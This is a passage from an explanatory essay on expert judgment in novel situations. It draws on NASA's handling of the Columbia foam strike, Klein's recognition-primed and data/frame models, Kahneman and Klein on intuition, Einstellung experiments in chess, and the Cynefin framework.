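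Crater predicted a gouge deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminum skin to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small projectiles and did not account for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile. For the RCC panels, a similar model based on tests with ice predicted that a strike at more than 15 degrees would penetrate. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam struck a panel at 21 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so the engineers judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. Some of them were uneasy about this, but they did no further analysis of the panels.

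Each of these adjustments may have been reasonable on its own. But the engineers explained away the models' predictions of damage and would presumably have accepted a prediction of no damage, so their analysis could hardly have raised the alarm.

By Monday the engineers had grown into the larger Debris Assessment Team and agreed that they needed pictures. In a log entry that morning, the debris was described as similar in size to the piece lost on STS-112, but by the engineers' estimates it had between three and eight times the volume. The comparison also left out that the earlier piece had hit a booster, while the new one had hit a wing.

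The Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight, next met on Tuesday, 21 January. The rules required daily meetings during a mission, but the team met only five times in sixteen days. Its chair, Linda Ham, said the strike was "not really a factor during the flight" because there was not much they could do about it. She was more interested in the argument NASA had used to keep flying after STS-112. She read it that day and e-mailed Dittemore that it was "lousy then and still is." If the argument was bad, it threatened the next launch, which she was due to help manage.

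The other two requests for images began the same day. A contractor manager phoned Lambert Austin, the shuttle program's head of integration, who called the Defense Department to ask what getting images would require. The Debris Assessment Team asked its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, to pursue images through his own engineering department. "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" Rocha wrote to his managers.

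On Wednesday morning Hale started the request to the military. Austin told Ham, who asked several managers whether anybody had a "requirement" for images. They said no. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible." He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

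By Thursday, a flight director had assured the crew that experts had no concern about the reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) or the tiles. He told them about the strike only in case a reporter asked them about it.

On Friday, 24 January, so many engineers came to hear the team's results that some had to stand in the hallway. The team said it did not know where the foam had hit and had used Crater far outside its range, but that its analysis showed no threat to the flight. An hour later Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, summarized this for Ham's team without showing the charts, though he did mention "a lot of uncertainty." Ham asked whether any damage would be "a turnaround issue only," and McCormack said it would. The official minutes of the meeting do not mention the debris.

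The Board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, in addition to the three requests. On Sunday, 19 January, Rocha asked whether the crew would inspect the wing, and nobody answered. Nobody asked the astronaut David Brown for the rest of his film of the tank. Officials at an unrelated meeting discussed military pictures and did nothing. NASA canceled Hale's effort, which had begun with Page's request. A headquarters manager raised the subject with two safety officials, but one had heard that the strike was in-family and the other deferred to the program. Rocha declined an offer to pursue images through Mission Control because he expected the managers to refuse. On 29 January, NASA accepted an offer of military help but gave it such low priority that nobody took a picture.

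Some of these opportunities were more useful than others, and the investigators counted them knowing how the flight ended. Brown's film could at best have shown foam missing from the tank, not a hole in the wing. Pictures of the wing might have shown the hole, but nobody at NASA found out how sharp they would be.

### Images needed evidence, and evidence needed images

The team could not predict the damage without a picture showing where the foam had struck, because a hit near the seal of the landing gear door was far more dangerous than one in the middle of the tiles. But a contractor manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need." The engineers supposed that to demonstrate one they would have to show that the shuttle was in danger, which they could not do without a picture. Most of them shrugged when investigators later asked what "mandatory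 need" meant.

Dunbar and Garud (2009), in *Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning*, call this a catch-22 and trace it to how the strike was classified. At NASA, an out-of-family event was supposed to lead to a "Tiger Team," a group of experts with the authority to ask questions and demand whatever they needed. Only the mission managers could create one. They considered the strike in-family, so the engineers investigated it as an ordinary working group with a deadline and little authority. Dunbar and Garud say the photo group applied the out-of-family label and appointed the engineers, whereas the Board attributes both steps mainly to United Space Alliance. In both accounts, the people who thought the event was new could not give it the priority of a new event.

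The classification also reversed the burden of proof. Normally NASA expected engineers to show that a flight was safe. Once managers had grouped the strike with earlier harmless ones, they assumed safety, and the engineers had to prove danger. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist whom the managers trusted, asked the Boeing analysts why they wanted pictures. They answered that the debris was as big as a large cooler and had struck at 500 miles an hour. He pressed them for more reasons, and they could not understand why the debris's size and speed were not enough.

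The managers could have asked for proof that the wing was intact, rather than proof that it was damaged. The engineers had neither, so the lack of evidence that defeated their request would have been a reason to grant it.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described a similar history in her 1996 study of the shuttle Challenger. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on a cold morning in January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its boosters. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights, though the designers had not meant them to erode at all. Each time, the shuttle came home, and engineers studied the damage and found a reason to accept it. They then compared any new damage with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from the rules because it has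 not yet caused harm.

Vaughan argues in *System Effects*, which covers both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, that the engineers and managers did not think they were breaking rules and that each decision to launch made sense to the people who made it. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle with anomalies on every mission, so one more did not stand out as a warning. NASA also could not have treated every hazard as an emergency. Dunbar and Garud report that by 2003 it listed 5,396 hazards for the shuttle and put 4,222 of them in its most serious category.

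The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, objected to this logic. He argued that if a part is not supposed to erode, erosion is a clue that something is wrong, and a safe landing does not make it evidence of safety.

Vaughan's idea fits the long history of foam loss very well. The Board's adoption of it adds less support than it might seem to, because Vaughan largely wrote the Board's chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). Her idea is also easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Engineers accept many departures from a design and turn out to be right, and they cannot use the idea alone to identify which departures will be fatal.

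This explanation fits the decision after STS-112 less well. The committee broke sharply with NASA's practice for earlier bipod losses and went against a recommendation from its own photo analysts. Ham also called the argument for flying lousy, which she would have had no reason to do if she had fully accepted foam loss as normal.

### What six harmless events can prove

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that organizations learn less from near misses than from failures because managers count a near miss as a success and then feel safer. To test how near misses affect people's choices, they ran an experiment in which all participants saw the same data about failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. They distinguished the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, since someone can know the official odds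 and still be less afraid after a few lucky escapes.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. Its scenarios included an approaching hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. When people saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, they underestimated the danger of the next hazard and took more risks. Near misses can also make people act, and the paper set out to explain when they do. The STS-112 foam strike was a near miss by this definition, because it was by chance that the foam hit a booster and not a wing. An experiment with written scenarios can't establish how much this effect influenced managers with years of experience and a schedule to keep, but it does show that people outside NASA make the same mistake.

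The safe landings were weak evidence that foam loss was harmless. Of the seven known losses from the left ramp, six were harmless and one destroyed Columbia. Suppose that each loss independently had the same chance *p* of destroying the shuttle. The chance that all six would be harmless is then (1 − *p*)⁶, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 0.39. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, six harmless losses therefore cannot rule out a 39 percent chance of disaster each time.

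That figure is an upper limit, and the real chance may have been much lower. But even if the chance of harm were one in ten, six harmless losses in a row would happen slightly more often than not. The limit also depends on which events one counts.

| Harmless events counted | Number | Highest chance of disaster they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The two largest losses from the ramp itself (STS-7 and STS-50) | 2 | 78% per loss |
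| The bipod losses NASA knew about | 4 | 53% per loss |
| All bipod losses before Columbia's last flight | 6 | 39% per loss |
| All flights before Columbia's last | 112 | 2.6% per flight |

Assuming the events were similar favors NASA, because a piece measuring one inch by three is weak evidence of what one the size of a cooler would do. NASA's argument relied on the last row, and even that record was consistent with a one in 38 chance that foam would destroy the shuttle on any given flight. NASA would have needed about 300 harmless bipod losses to bring the upper limit on the risk from a single loss down to 1 percent. At one loss every ten flights, that would have taken some 3,000 flights.

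A good record can still be reassuring if people also have physical reasons to expect safety. NASA had some for the tiles. In a 1990 study that the Board describes, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about one in 1,000 per mission. Debris accounted for some 40 percent of that risk, or about one in 2,500. But the study covered tiles, and the foam broke an RCC panel. For the panels, NASA had the ice tests, the belief that foam was too light to damage them, and the record of safe landings.

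### A wrong frame, scattered knowledge, or the schedule?

Weick returned to frames in a 2005 chapter on Columbia, *Making Sense of Blurred Images*. He examined how people turned a few fuzzy film images into a definite category and lost details each time they gave what they saw a simpler name. He thought that organizations that avoid this mistake look for signs of failure and distrust simple labels.

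Dunbar and Garud build on Weick's work but focus on how knowledge was distributed across NASA. Different groups knew different things and judged the strike by different standards. The engineers asked whether the crew was safe, and the managers also asked whether the flights would stay on schedule. The strike meant something different under each standard, and because NASA used both at once, it could not settle on one meaning before time ran out.

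There is good evidence that the knowledge was scattered. The experienced users of Crater were in California. None of the flight's managers had the clearance to know what military cameras could do. Some people listening by telephone to the 24 January meeting could not hear Schomburg give his opinion. But it is harder to argue that the managers lacked the essential facts. On 22 January Ham asked whether they could say that no foam loss would ever endanger the orbiter. Austin replied "NO," and named the RCC panels among the most critical areas. Schomburg wrote that a large enough piece could lead to the loss of the vehicle and crew, though he did not expect it this time. Two days later McCormack told the managers that the size, location and angle of the strike were uncertain, and nobody asked him a technical question.

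Pooling everyone's knowledge might not have been enough, because the worried engineers shared part of the wrong frame. They feared for the tiles and the landing gear door, but convinced themselves that the RCC was not in danger. On 26 January, after Boeing had finished its analysis of the landing gear door, Rocha himself wrote to his managers that there was no safety-of-flight issue. The next day other engineers began discussing how to land with two flat tires, without considering that the shuttle might break up long before reaching the runway.

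A direct test in July 2003 disproved the belief about RCC. Researchers at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas fired a block of foam weighing less than two pounds at a wing panel at more than 500 miles an hour, and it knocked a hole about 16 inches across. Engineers could have tried something similar in 1984, when they calibrated their model of the panels, but at the time they thought ice was the only realistic threat.

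The frame therefore explains what people looked for and why few of them examined the RCC closely, but not why the managers refused a picture that the engineers thought essential. The managers could have been wrong about the foam and still checked, and a check would have corrected them.

Pressure to keep to the schedule explains some of this refusal. NASA had to fly ten missions in less than sixteen months to meet its date for the space station, and headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. Ham worried about the time it would take to turn Columbia for a photograph, since the science experiments would have to stop. The schedule explanation is most convincing for the decision after STS-112, when logging an anomaly would have threatened a particular launch. It can't fully explain how NASA treated foam loss, because NASA had been closing foam anomalies on weak grounds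 since 1983, long before the date was set.

Hierarchy made it harder for the engineers to object. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told the Board they feared ridicule if they spoke up. They sent their main request for images through the engineering department rather than the mission's chain of command, so managers assumed the engineers wanted the images but didn't need them. Three requests went up by three routes, and Ham spent part of Wednesday finding out who was behind them rather than why they wanted the images. The managers later said anyone with a safety concern had a duty to raise it.

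Ham and Schomburg also thought that nothing could be done for a badly damaged shuttle in orbit. This belief gets less attention than the others, but it did a lot of harm, because anyone who held it had no reason to request images of the shuttle, whatever they thought about foam. Investigators later worked out a rescue and a repair that might have saved the crew. Nobody explored either one during the flight, because the managers never accepted that the crew was in danger.

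NASA had handled a similar strike differently fourteen years earlier. In December 1988, on the second flight after Challenger, debris hit the shuttle Atlantis about 85 seconds after launch. The next day, Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. The commander, Hoot Gibson, said that Atlantis looked as if somebody had blasted it with a shotgun. It landed with 707 pits and a missing tile. A thick aluminum plate that happened to be under the missing tile may have saved the shuttle.

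The comparison is imperfect because Columbia carried no robot arm on its last flight, and inspecting it would have required a spacewalk or outside help. But in 1988 the shuttle program was already a large hierarchy with its knowledge spread over many centers and contractors, and people still looked for damage. They had lost a crew less than three years before, and they had not yet seen bipod foam come off on repeated flights without doing serious harm.

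## How do experts recognize a situation, and when does intuition fail?

NASA's managers judged the foam strike on Columbia by its likeness to earlier ones. People who know a job well judge situations this way many times a day, and it usually works. The psychologist Gary Klein has studied how they do it since the 1980s, when he and his colleagues began interviewing fire commanders. His recognition-primed decision model explains how experienced people can choose a sensible action within seconds, without comparing alternatives, by recognizing what kind of situation they face. The model also suggests that they can go wrong when an event is of a new kind, because it may match nothing they know or may match the wrong thing.

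### From cues to action

A fire officer arriving at a burning house notices the color of the smoke, where the flames are and how old the building is, and these cues match a type of fire he has met many times. In the later version of Klein's model, once he recognizes the type, he knows what to expect in the next few minutes, which cues to watch and what goal is realistic, which might be saving the building or only the people in it. A typical action comes to mind at the same time, such as taking a hose in through the front door.

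The most important claim in Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a short summary on his website, is that experience lets people think of a plausible option first. If a commander has a moment, he imagines carrying out that action, which Klein calls mental simulation. If he foresees no trouble, he gives the order. If he foresees a problem, he changes the plan. If he can't fix it, he drops the plan and imagines the next most typical one, without ever comparing two options side by side.

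Klein describes three variants of the process, which differ in what the officer is unsure about. In a simple match, he recognizes both the situation and the response, and acts at once. When the situation is unclear, he has to diagnose it before choosing an action. When he understands the situation but doubts the action, he tests it by imagining how it would play out.

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes how a commander diagnosed a fire at a plastics factory. He saw smoke at the front and aimed his hoses at its source. If the water had been hitting the heart of the fire, the smoke would have turned whitish within a minute. It didn't, so he concluded the fire was burning further inside. Then his crew reported part of the roof felt spongy. He went up to check, because beginners think every roof feels spongy. When he felt it himself,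 he ordered everyone off, because the fire was probably right below them.

Their best example of simulation is a rescue. A semi-conscious woman hung face down on the metal supports of a sign below a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The commander took less than a minute to decide how to secure her. He imagined turning her over to attach the usual harness, which fastens from the front, and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He imagined attaching it from behind, and thought it would strain her back. A rescue strap had the same drawbacks. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can go on from behind, and called for one.

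Ladder belts are made to fit over thick coats, and the woman was so slender that she slipped through hers and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander had pictured how to fasten the belt but apparently hadn't considered whether it would fit. He realized afterward that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

### What the officers reported

These cases come from interviews with 26 officers with an average of 23 years of experience. The officers described 32 difficult incidents, nearly all of them fires. The researchers identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have acted differently. The researchers had expected officers under time pressure to compare only two options, an idea they thought radical, but in most cases the officers reported considering just one.

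| How the officer decided | Pumping station fire | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized a type of situation | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Devised a new option | 4 | 7 |

Recognition accounted for 127 of the 156 decisions (81 percent). The pumping station fire has its own column because the officers in charge had never seen anything like it. An oil tank ruptured and caught fire in midwinter, with a wind chill of 40 below zero, and the flames rose more than 50 feet. The site had no water and very little foam. Fire companies from six small towns struggled for two days without finding a way to attack the fire, then spent the third day planning. "Our heads were like stone," one commander said. They brought in consultants who had experience with fires this large and immediately saw what to do.

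Recognition accounted for 45 percent of the decisions at the pumping station and 87 percent of those elsewhere. One fire is weak evidence, and the chiefs there made most decisions as a group, which may itself lead to more discussion. But such a difference is expected if recognition depends on having seen similar situations before.

The interviews have several weaknesses as evidence. The officers relied on memory, and four of the incidents had happened more than five years earlier. People also have limited insight into their own thinking, so an officer who compared two options in a second might remember only the one he chose. The officers seldom thought they had made decisions, so the interviewers had to find the alternatives, sometimes by suggesting ones that only a novice would consider. Counting such moments as decisions raises the share attributed to recognition, since nobody stops to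 compare a sensible action with a foolish one. The researchers also did not formally check whether two people would classify the decisions in the same way.

The results are more credible because the interviewers looked first for evidence that officers had compared options, and considered other explanations only when they found none. They also chose difficult incidents, which should have produced more deliberation than usual. Still, Klein and colleagues offered the results as a source of hypotheses, not firm evidence for their model. They studied how officers made decisions but didn't score the quality of those decisions, so the 81 percent is not a success rate.

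### Too hot and too quiet

Klein's best-known example of intuition is a lieutenant who pulled his crew out of a burning house without knowing why. The story evidently comes from an incident in the 1988 study, where the officer is a captain recalling a fire from ten years before. He led his men into the first floor of a house and found flames toward the back. They sprayed the flames with water, which should have cooled the room, but it stayed intensely hot and was strangely quiet. The captain had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and soon afterward the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, where the water could not reach it, and the floor had muffled its noise.

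The captain credited his decision to a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues thought the fire had not behaved as he expected. In the fires he knew, heat came with noise, and a room grew cooler when the crew put water on the flames. Neither heat in a burning house nor a quiet room is strange on its own, but he had never encountered the two together.

Experienced people form expectations when they recognize a type of situation, so they can notice that something does not fit without knowing what it is. A novice who did not know how loud a fire should be could have stood in the same room and noticed only the heat.

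It helped that the captain didn't need a diagnosis. Leaving the building was a good response to most of the possible problems, and if nothing had been wrong, it would have delayed the firefighting by a few minutes. The engineers who worried about Columbia, by contrast, needed their managers' approval to act, and a sense that something doesn't fit is hard to defend to a manager who wants reasons.

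An appendix to the study gives a fuller and less clear-cut account of the fire. The captain told his men to leave but stayed behind himself because they thought a colleague was missing. He had gone to a window to ask about the man and call for another hose when the floor of the next room fell in, and he jumped out. Since he asked for another hose, he may still have partly believed this was the kind of fire he had come to fight.

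Only three of the 156 decisions began with a mismatch like this one, and the researchers heard about them from officers who survived. They did not count officers who felt uneasy and pulled out unnecessarily, or those who felt no unease before a floor gave way. So experts can sometimes detect a misfit they can't explain, but we can't tell from this study how often.

### When to trust a feeling of recognition

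Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgment, did not share Klein's admiration for experts. As a young man he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he still felt that he understood each one even after statistics showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing. Kahneman and Klein (2009) explored their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* and were surprised to find that they agreed about most things. Kahneman accepted, for example, that researchers had found recognition-primed decisions in other fields, including military command and the management of offshore oil installations.

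Both men regard intuition as recognition, so it can be no better than the patterns a person has stored in memory. They conclude that it deserves trust under two conditions. First, the environment must be regular, meaning that observable cues are reliably connected with what happens next. Second, people must have had the chance to learn those connections through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

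Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test is positive, and researchers who questioned them closely found that they were using signs not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers do not meet the conditions, because a share's price already reflects what the public knows about its future. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus among researchers since the 1990s that this kind of expertise exists but develops only in certain circumstances.

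Practice can also teach people the wrong thing. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them and made his predictions come true. NASA's managers also got misleading feedback each time a shuttle lost foam and landed safely.

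An unprecedented event fails the condition about learning by definition, because nobody can have practiced for it. It can also be irregular for someone relying on intuition, even when it follows physical laws. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose supports had unexpectedly lost some of their protection against heat. Heat weakens a structure in a lawful way, so an engineer with the right measurements might have predicted what would happen. But the cues that the firefighters had learned to read in other buildings no longer had their usual connection with danger.

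People can feel sure of an intuition even when it is wrong. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence agrees, and several weak observations can agree perfectly, especially if they repeat one another. Experts can be good at spotting anomalies in the world, but they are poor at telling where their own judgments come from. The captain noticed an anomaly because the fire beneath him changed the heat and sound of the room. If a new kind of event looks like an old one, experts will mistake it for the old one, feel as confident as usual, and have no anomaly to notice.

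The people in charge at a new event are also likely to be experts in something close to it. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers some of a professional's tasks and not others. Weather forecasters, for instance, are better at predicting temperature than hail. Klein thinks forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and suffer for their mistakes, usually know when to refer a question to somebody else. Kahneman is thinking more of financiers and intelligence analysts, whose success with short-term judgments makes them overconfident about the long term. Each may be right about the people he has studied, but in a new kind of event there may be no better expert to refer a question to.

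### How a familiar answer hides a better one

Psychologists have found that people who misread a situation struggle to see it differently, even when they try. This difficulty, called the Einstellung effect after the German word for a mental set, makes the initial mistake matter more.

In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with imaginary jugs. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, give an example with jugs of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jug, pour off 21 units, and then pour off 3 units twice. Luchins set five problems that this method would solve, followed by two that also had a shorter solution. If the jugs hold 23, 49 and 3 units and the target is 20, the practiced method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is simpler to fill the 23-unit jug and pour off 3.

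*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that after five practice problems, more than 80 percent of Luchins's participants missed a shorter method. He then gave them a problem that only the shorter method would solve, and 64 percent failed it. In a group that had skipped the practice problems, only 5 percent failed.

Because five practice problems don't make anyone an expert, Bilalić and colleagues studied chess players, whose ratings measure their strength precisely. They showed strong players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. Every player first noticed a "smothered mate," a famous sequence that wins in five moves, but a less familiar sequence wins in three. Players who missed the three-move win then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this altered position.

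| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the shorter win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 5.5 | 100% | Not tested |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

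All the strong players who missed the shorter win could find it once the familiar one was gone. With the familiar win available, the strong players did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did without it. Players that much weaker would have almost no chance of beating them. The groups were small, with 6 to 11 players at each level, but a second experiment using four positions more like those in ordinary games gave a similar result. In that experiment, 35 percent of Candidate Masters found the best move when a good familiar one was available, compared with 47 percent of average players when it was not.

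After seeing both solutions to the first problem, twelve other strong players predicted that 74 percent of Masters and 59 percent of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one. In fact, 18 percent of Masters and no Candidate Masters found it.

In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recorded chess players' eye movements. After finding the smothered mate, Candidate Masters said they were looking for a shorter solution, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. The researchers think the first idea draws attention toward whatever fits it, so people sincerely believe they are searching with an open mind. The effect also lingered. Players who had not seen the original position solved the altered one in 37 seconds, while those who had already struggled with the original took 78.

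Chess differs from a crisis because the smothered mate is a correct answer, and a player who settles for it still wins. Once it stopped working, every expert found the alternative, if slowly. Chess players can also check a winning sequence in their heads, whereas the engineers working on Columbia had no quick way to discover that they were wrong about the wing. The experiments are good evidence that a workable idea can keep experts from finding a better one, but much weaker evidence that experts stick to an idea that has plainly failed.

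### Does expertise make people rigid?

The management scholar Erik Dane argued in 2010 that as people gain expertise, their understanding of how their field works becomes more stable, which makes it harder for them to adapt when something changes. He called this cognitive entrenchment. He did not think it was inevitable, and he expected experts to stay more flexible if they worked in changing conditions or gave some of their attention to things outside their field.

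The psychologist Robert Sternberg had made a similar argument earlier, and he and a colleague tested it on bridge players. Deep changes to the rules hurt the experts' play more than the novices', although the experts still played better. Other evidence for rigidity is weaker. In one study that Bilalić and colleagues review, waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water in a tilted container. A better-controlled replication found that people with more experience handling liquids did better.

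The chess results count against any simple version of the argument, since the strongest players were the least affected. In a third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues tested twelve players who specialized in one line of play. The players correctly rejected a standard plan in one position, then saw a similar position where that plan was the best choice. Four of the five Grand Masters found it and none of the other seven players did, so even among very good players, those with more expertise were more flexible.

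Bilalić and colleagues do not accept the bridge study as a test of experts, because bridge with new rules is a new game in which nobody is an expert yet. This is a fair reply to the claim that experts are rigid in their own field. But an unprecedented event is rather like a game whose rules have changed, so the bridge players may show better than the Grand Masters how experts respond to one. The Grand Masters preferred a rarer pattern to a common one, but they probably had both in memory, and they were not asked to recognize something for which they had no pattern. Even under the new rules, the bridge experts beat the novices, which is a reason not to hand a strange situation over to newcomers.

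### Keeping or replacing a frame

The recognition-primed model is mainly about how people act on their understanding of a situation. Gary Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman introduced the data/frame model in 2006 to describe how that understanding changes. Klein's *Data-Frame Theory* describes how people fit data into a frame and also fit a frame around the data. A few early cues suggest a frame, which then guides the search for more cues.

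Once people have a frame, they can elaborate it by adding details that fit. When a detail does not fit, they may question the frame. They can then preserve the frame by explaining the detail away, or replace the frame with another.

A commander in the fireground study did most of this at a single apartment building. He expected a trash fire in the basement, and the absence of smoke at the front of the building fitted that expectation. In the basement he found the laundry chute in flames. He elaborated his account to include a fire climbing the chute, which a crew could stop from above, and sent a hose to the second floor. Then he found that the fire had passed the third floor, and he saw smoke coming from the eaves. He now pictured the fire reaching the top of the chute and spreading under the fourth-floor ceiling toward the front of the building. He stopped trying to contain it, called for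 more crews and made rescue the priority. The front stairs, which had hardly mattered to him before, now had to stay clear.

Preserving a frame can be sensible, because instruments fail and witnesses make mistakes. Boeing's engineers had some reason to preserve theirs when they discounted the predicted damage to Columbia's tiles. But preserving a frame against mounting evidence is what researchers call a fixation error, which is well known in medical teams. Klein's model has no rule for how much contrary evidence is enough to give up a frame, so it can't be used to distinguish sensible preservation from fixation while events are unfolding.

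This also makes the model hard to test. A researcher can describe whatever people do after a surprising cue as questioning, preserving or replacing a frame. In *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, Sieck, Klein and colleagues concluded that the data appeared to support the model, but support of this kind is easy to find. The model is more useful as a vocabulary, because it distinguishes doubting a frame from having another one ready. The captain in the burning house, for example, doubted his frame but never needed a replacement.

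Experts and novices elaborate, question and replace frames in the same way, according to the discussion of the model in Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*. If so, the expert's advantage is having more and better frames to choose from, and it shrinks when none of them fits. The chiefs at the pumping station readily doubted that this was an ordinary fire, but they had no other frame to use until the consultants arrived. The consultants could help only because they were already familiar with large oil fires.

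## Can a framework such as Cynefin show what kind of situation one is in?

Klein's data/frame model describes how people keep or replace a frame, but it has no rule for deciding when to do so. Some researchers and consultants have tried to help by sorting situations into kinds, each with its own way of responding. Managers who knew which kind they faced would know whether to follow a procedure, call in an expert or try something small and watch the result. A well-known example is Cynefin (pronounced ku-NEV-in), which the consultant Dave Snowden developed with colleagues while advising companies and governments. The name is a Welsh word that roughly means habitat.

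### The five domains

In *The new dynamics of strategy* (2003), Kurtz and Snowden objected to the assumption that every situation has an underlying order that people could find with enough time and data. They described four domains that differ in how causes relate to effects, and a fifth for situations that people have not yet placed in one of the four. In *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making* (2007), Snowden and Boone presented the framework to business readers and renamed two of the domains. Some of the names have changed again since then.

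| Domain | Older names | Cause and effect | Order of action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Known, simple, obvious | Plain to any reasonable person | Sense, categorize, respond | A borrower pays too little, and a clerk looks up the rule |
| Complicated | Knowable | Discoverable through analysis or expertise | Sense, analyze, respond | An engine knocks, and a mechanic finds out why |
| Complex | None | Understandable only afterward, and may not repeat | Probe, sense, respond | Teachers supervise children at play |
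| Chaotic | Chaos | Nobody can perceive any | Act, sense, respond | New York's mayor responds to the attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| Confused | Disorder | People do not know which of the others applies | Split the problem and place each part | Rival factions argue about what is going on |

The distinction between complicated and complex situations matters most in practice. Snowden and Boone illustrate it with a Ferrari, which is complicated, and a rainforest, which is complex. An expert mechanic can take the car apart and put it back together unchanged, but the forest keeps changing while people study it. For complex situations, they recommend probes, small experiments that do little harm if they fail.

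Kurtz and Snowden illustrate this with a group of West Point graduates who had to manage a kindergarten's playtime. They set objectives, prepared backup plans and tried to impose order, but the result was chaos. Experienced teachers let the children play freely at first, then encourage some of the patterns that form and break up others.

In a chaotic situation there is no time for experiments, so someone has to act first and see what happens. The action should still suit what people can perceive. If a theater is on fire, Kurtz and Snowden would tell the crowd that the exits are under the blinking orange lights. Telling people to come to the back would be less useful, because in a panic they might not know where the back is.

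One event can belong to several domains. After a gunman killed seven people in a restaurant near Chicago in 1993, deputy police chief Walter Gasior had to calm the immediate panic, keep the department's routine work going, call in experts and reassure the town over the following weeks. Snowden and Boone assign these tasks, in order, to the chaotic, clear, complicated and complex domains. They praise Gasior for holding a public forum to reassure the town and think a statement from experts might have cost him its trust. They may be right, but they classified his tasks after he had succeeded at them.

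### When people trust a routine for too long

Diagrams of Cynefin put the clear domain next to the chaotic one because the framework's developers think people can fall straight from clear into chaotic. An organization has a procedure that works, so its members stop looking for signs that it might fail. When circumstances change, they fit what they see to the old model and punish people who object. The procedure seems to work until it breaks down completely, and by then nobody is ready to do anything else.

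Kurtz and Snowden call this asymmetric collapse and claim it becomes more likely the longer the stability has lasted. Snowden and Boone write that most falls into chaos happen because success has made people complacent.

The idea is plausible, and it resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance and Lanir's warning about organizations that are good at preventing ordinary surprises. But the examples are weak. Kurtz and Snowden cite the trial of Galileo, when the Catholic Church let astronomers calculate as if the earth went round the sun, provided nobody said it really did. That position may have been untenable, but it hardly led to an abrupt fall into chaos. Snowden and Boone point to dominant technologies that newer ones displaced. Neither pair of writers counts the routines people have trusted for decades without disaster, so the examples can't show whether long stability makes collapse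 more likely.

### What the European field guide adds

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2021), published a field guide to crises that Snowden wrote with the designer Alessandro Rancati. The guide uses the newer names "clear" and "confused," and describes the boundary between clear and chaotic as a cliff. It also gives more attention to the confused domain, where it says most crises begin. People who don't realize they are confused are in danger, but those who do can deliberately put off choosing a domain while they look for more evidence, a state the guide calls "aporetic," from the Greek word for puzzlement.

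The guide divides the response to a crisis into four stages: people assess the situation, adapt to it, find new uses for what they already have, and record what they have learned. They begin by asking whether they had thought such an event possible, whether they have a plan for it, and whether they are sure they have understood the event correctly. If the answers are yes, they follow the plan but keep watching for observations that don't fit their first assessment. Otherwise, they treat their usual procedures with caution.

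The guide also recommends asking a varied group of people to assess the situation separately, before they can influence one another. It cites a study in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules and 83 percent missed a picture of a gorilla on the last scan. The guide claims that the few who saw it changed their minds after talking to the rest, but does not explain how anyone established this. The advice is sensible even if that claim is wrong, because separate assessments preserve a minority view long enough for someone to examine it.

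### Drawing the line at novelty

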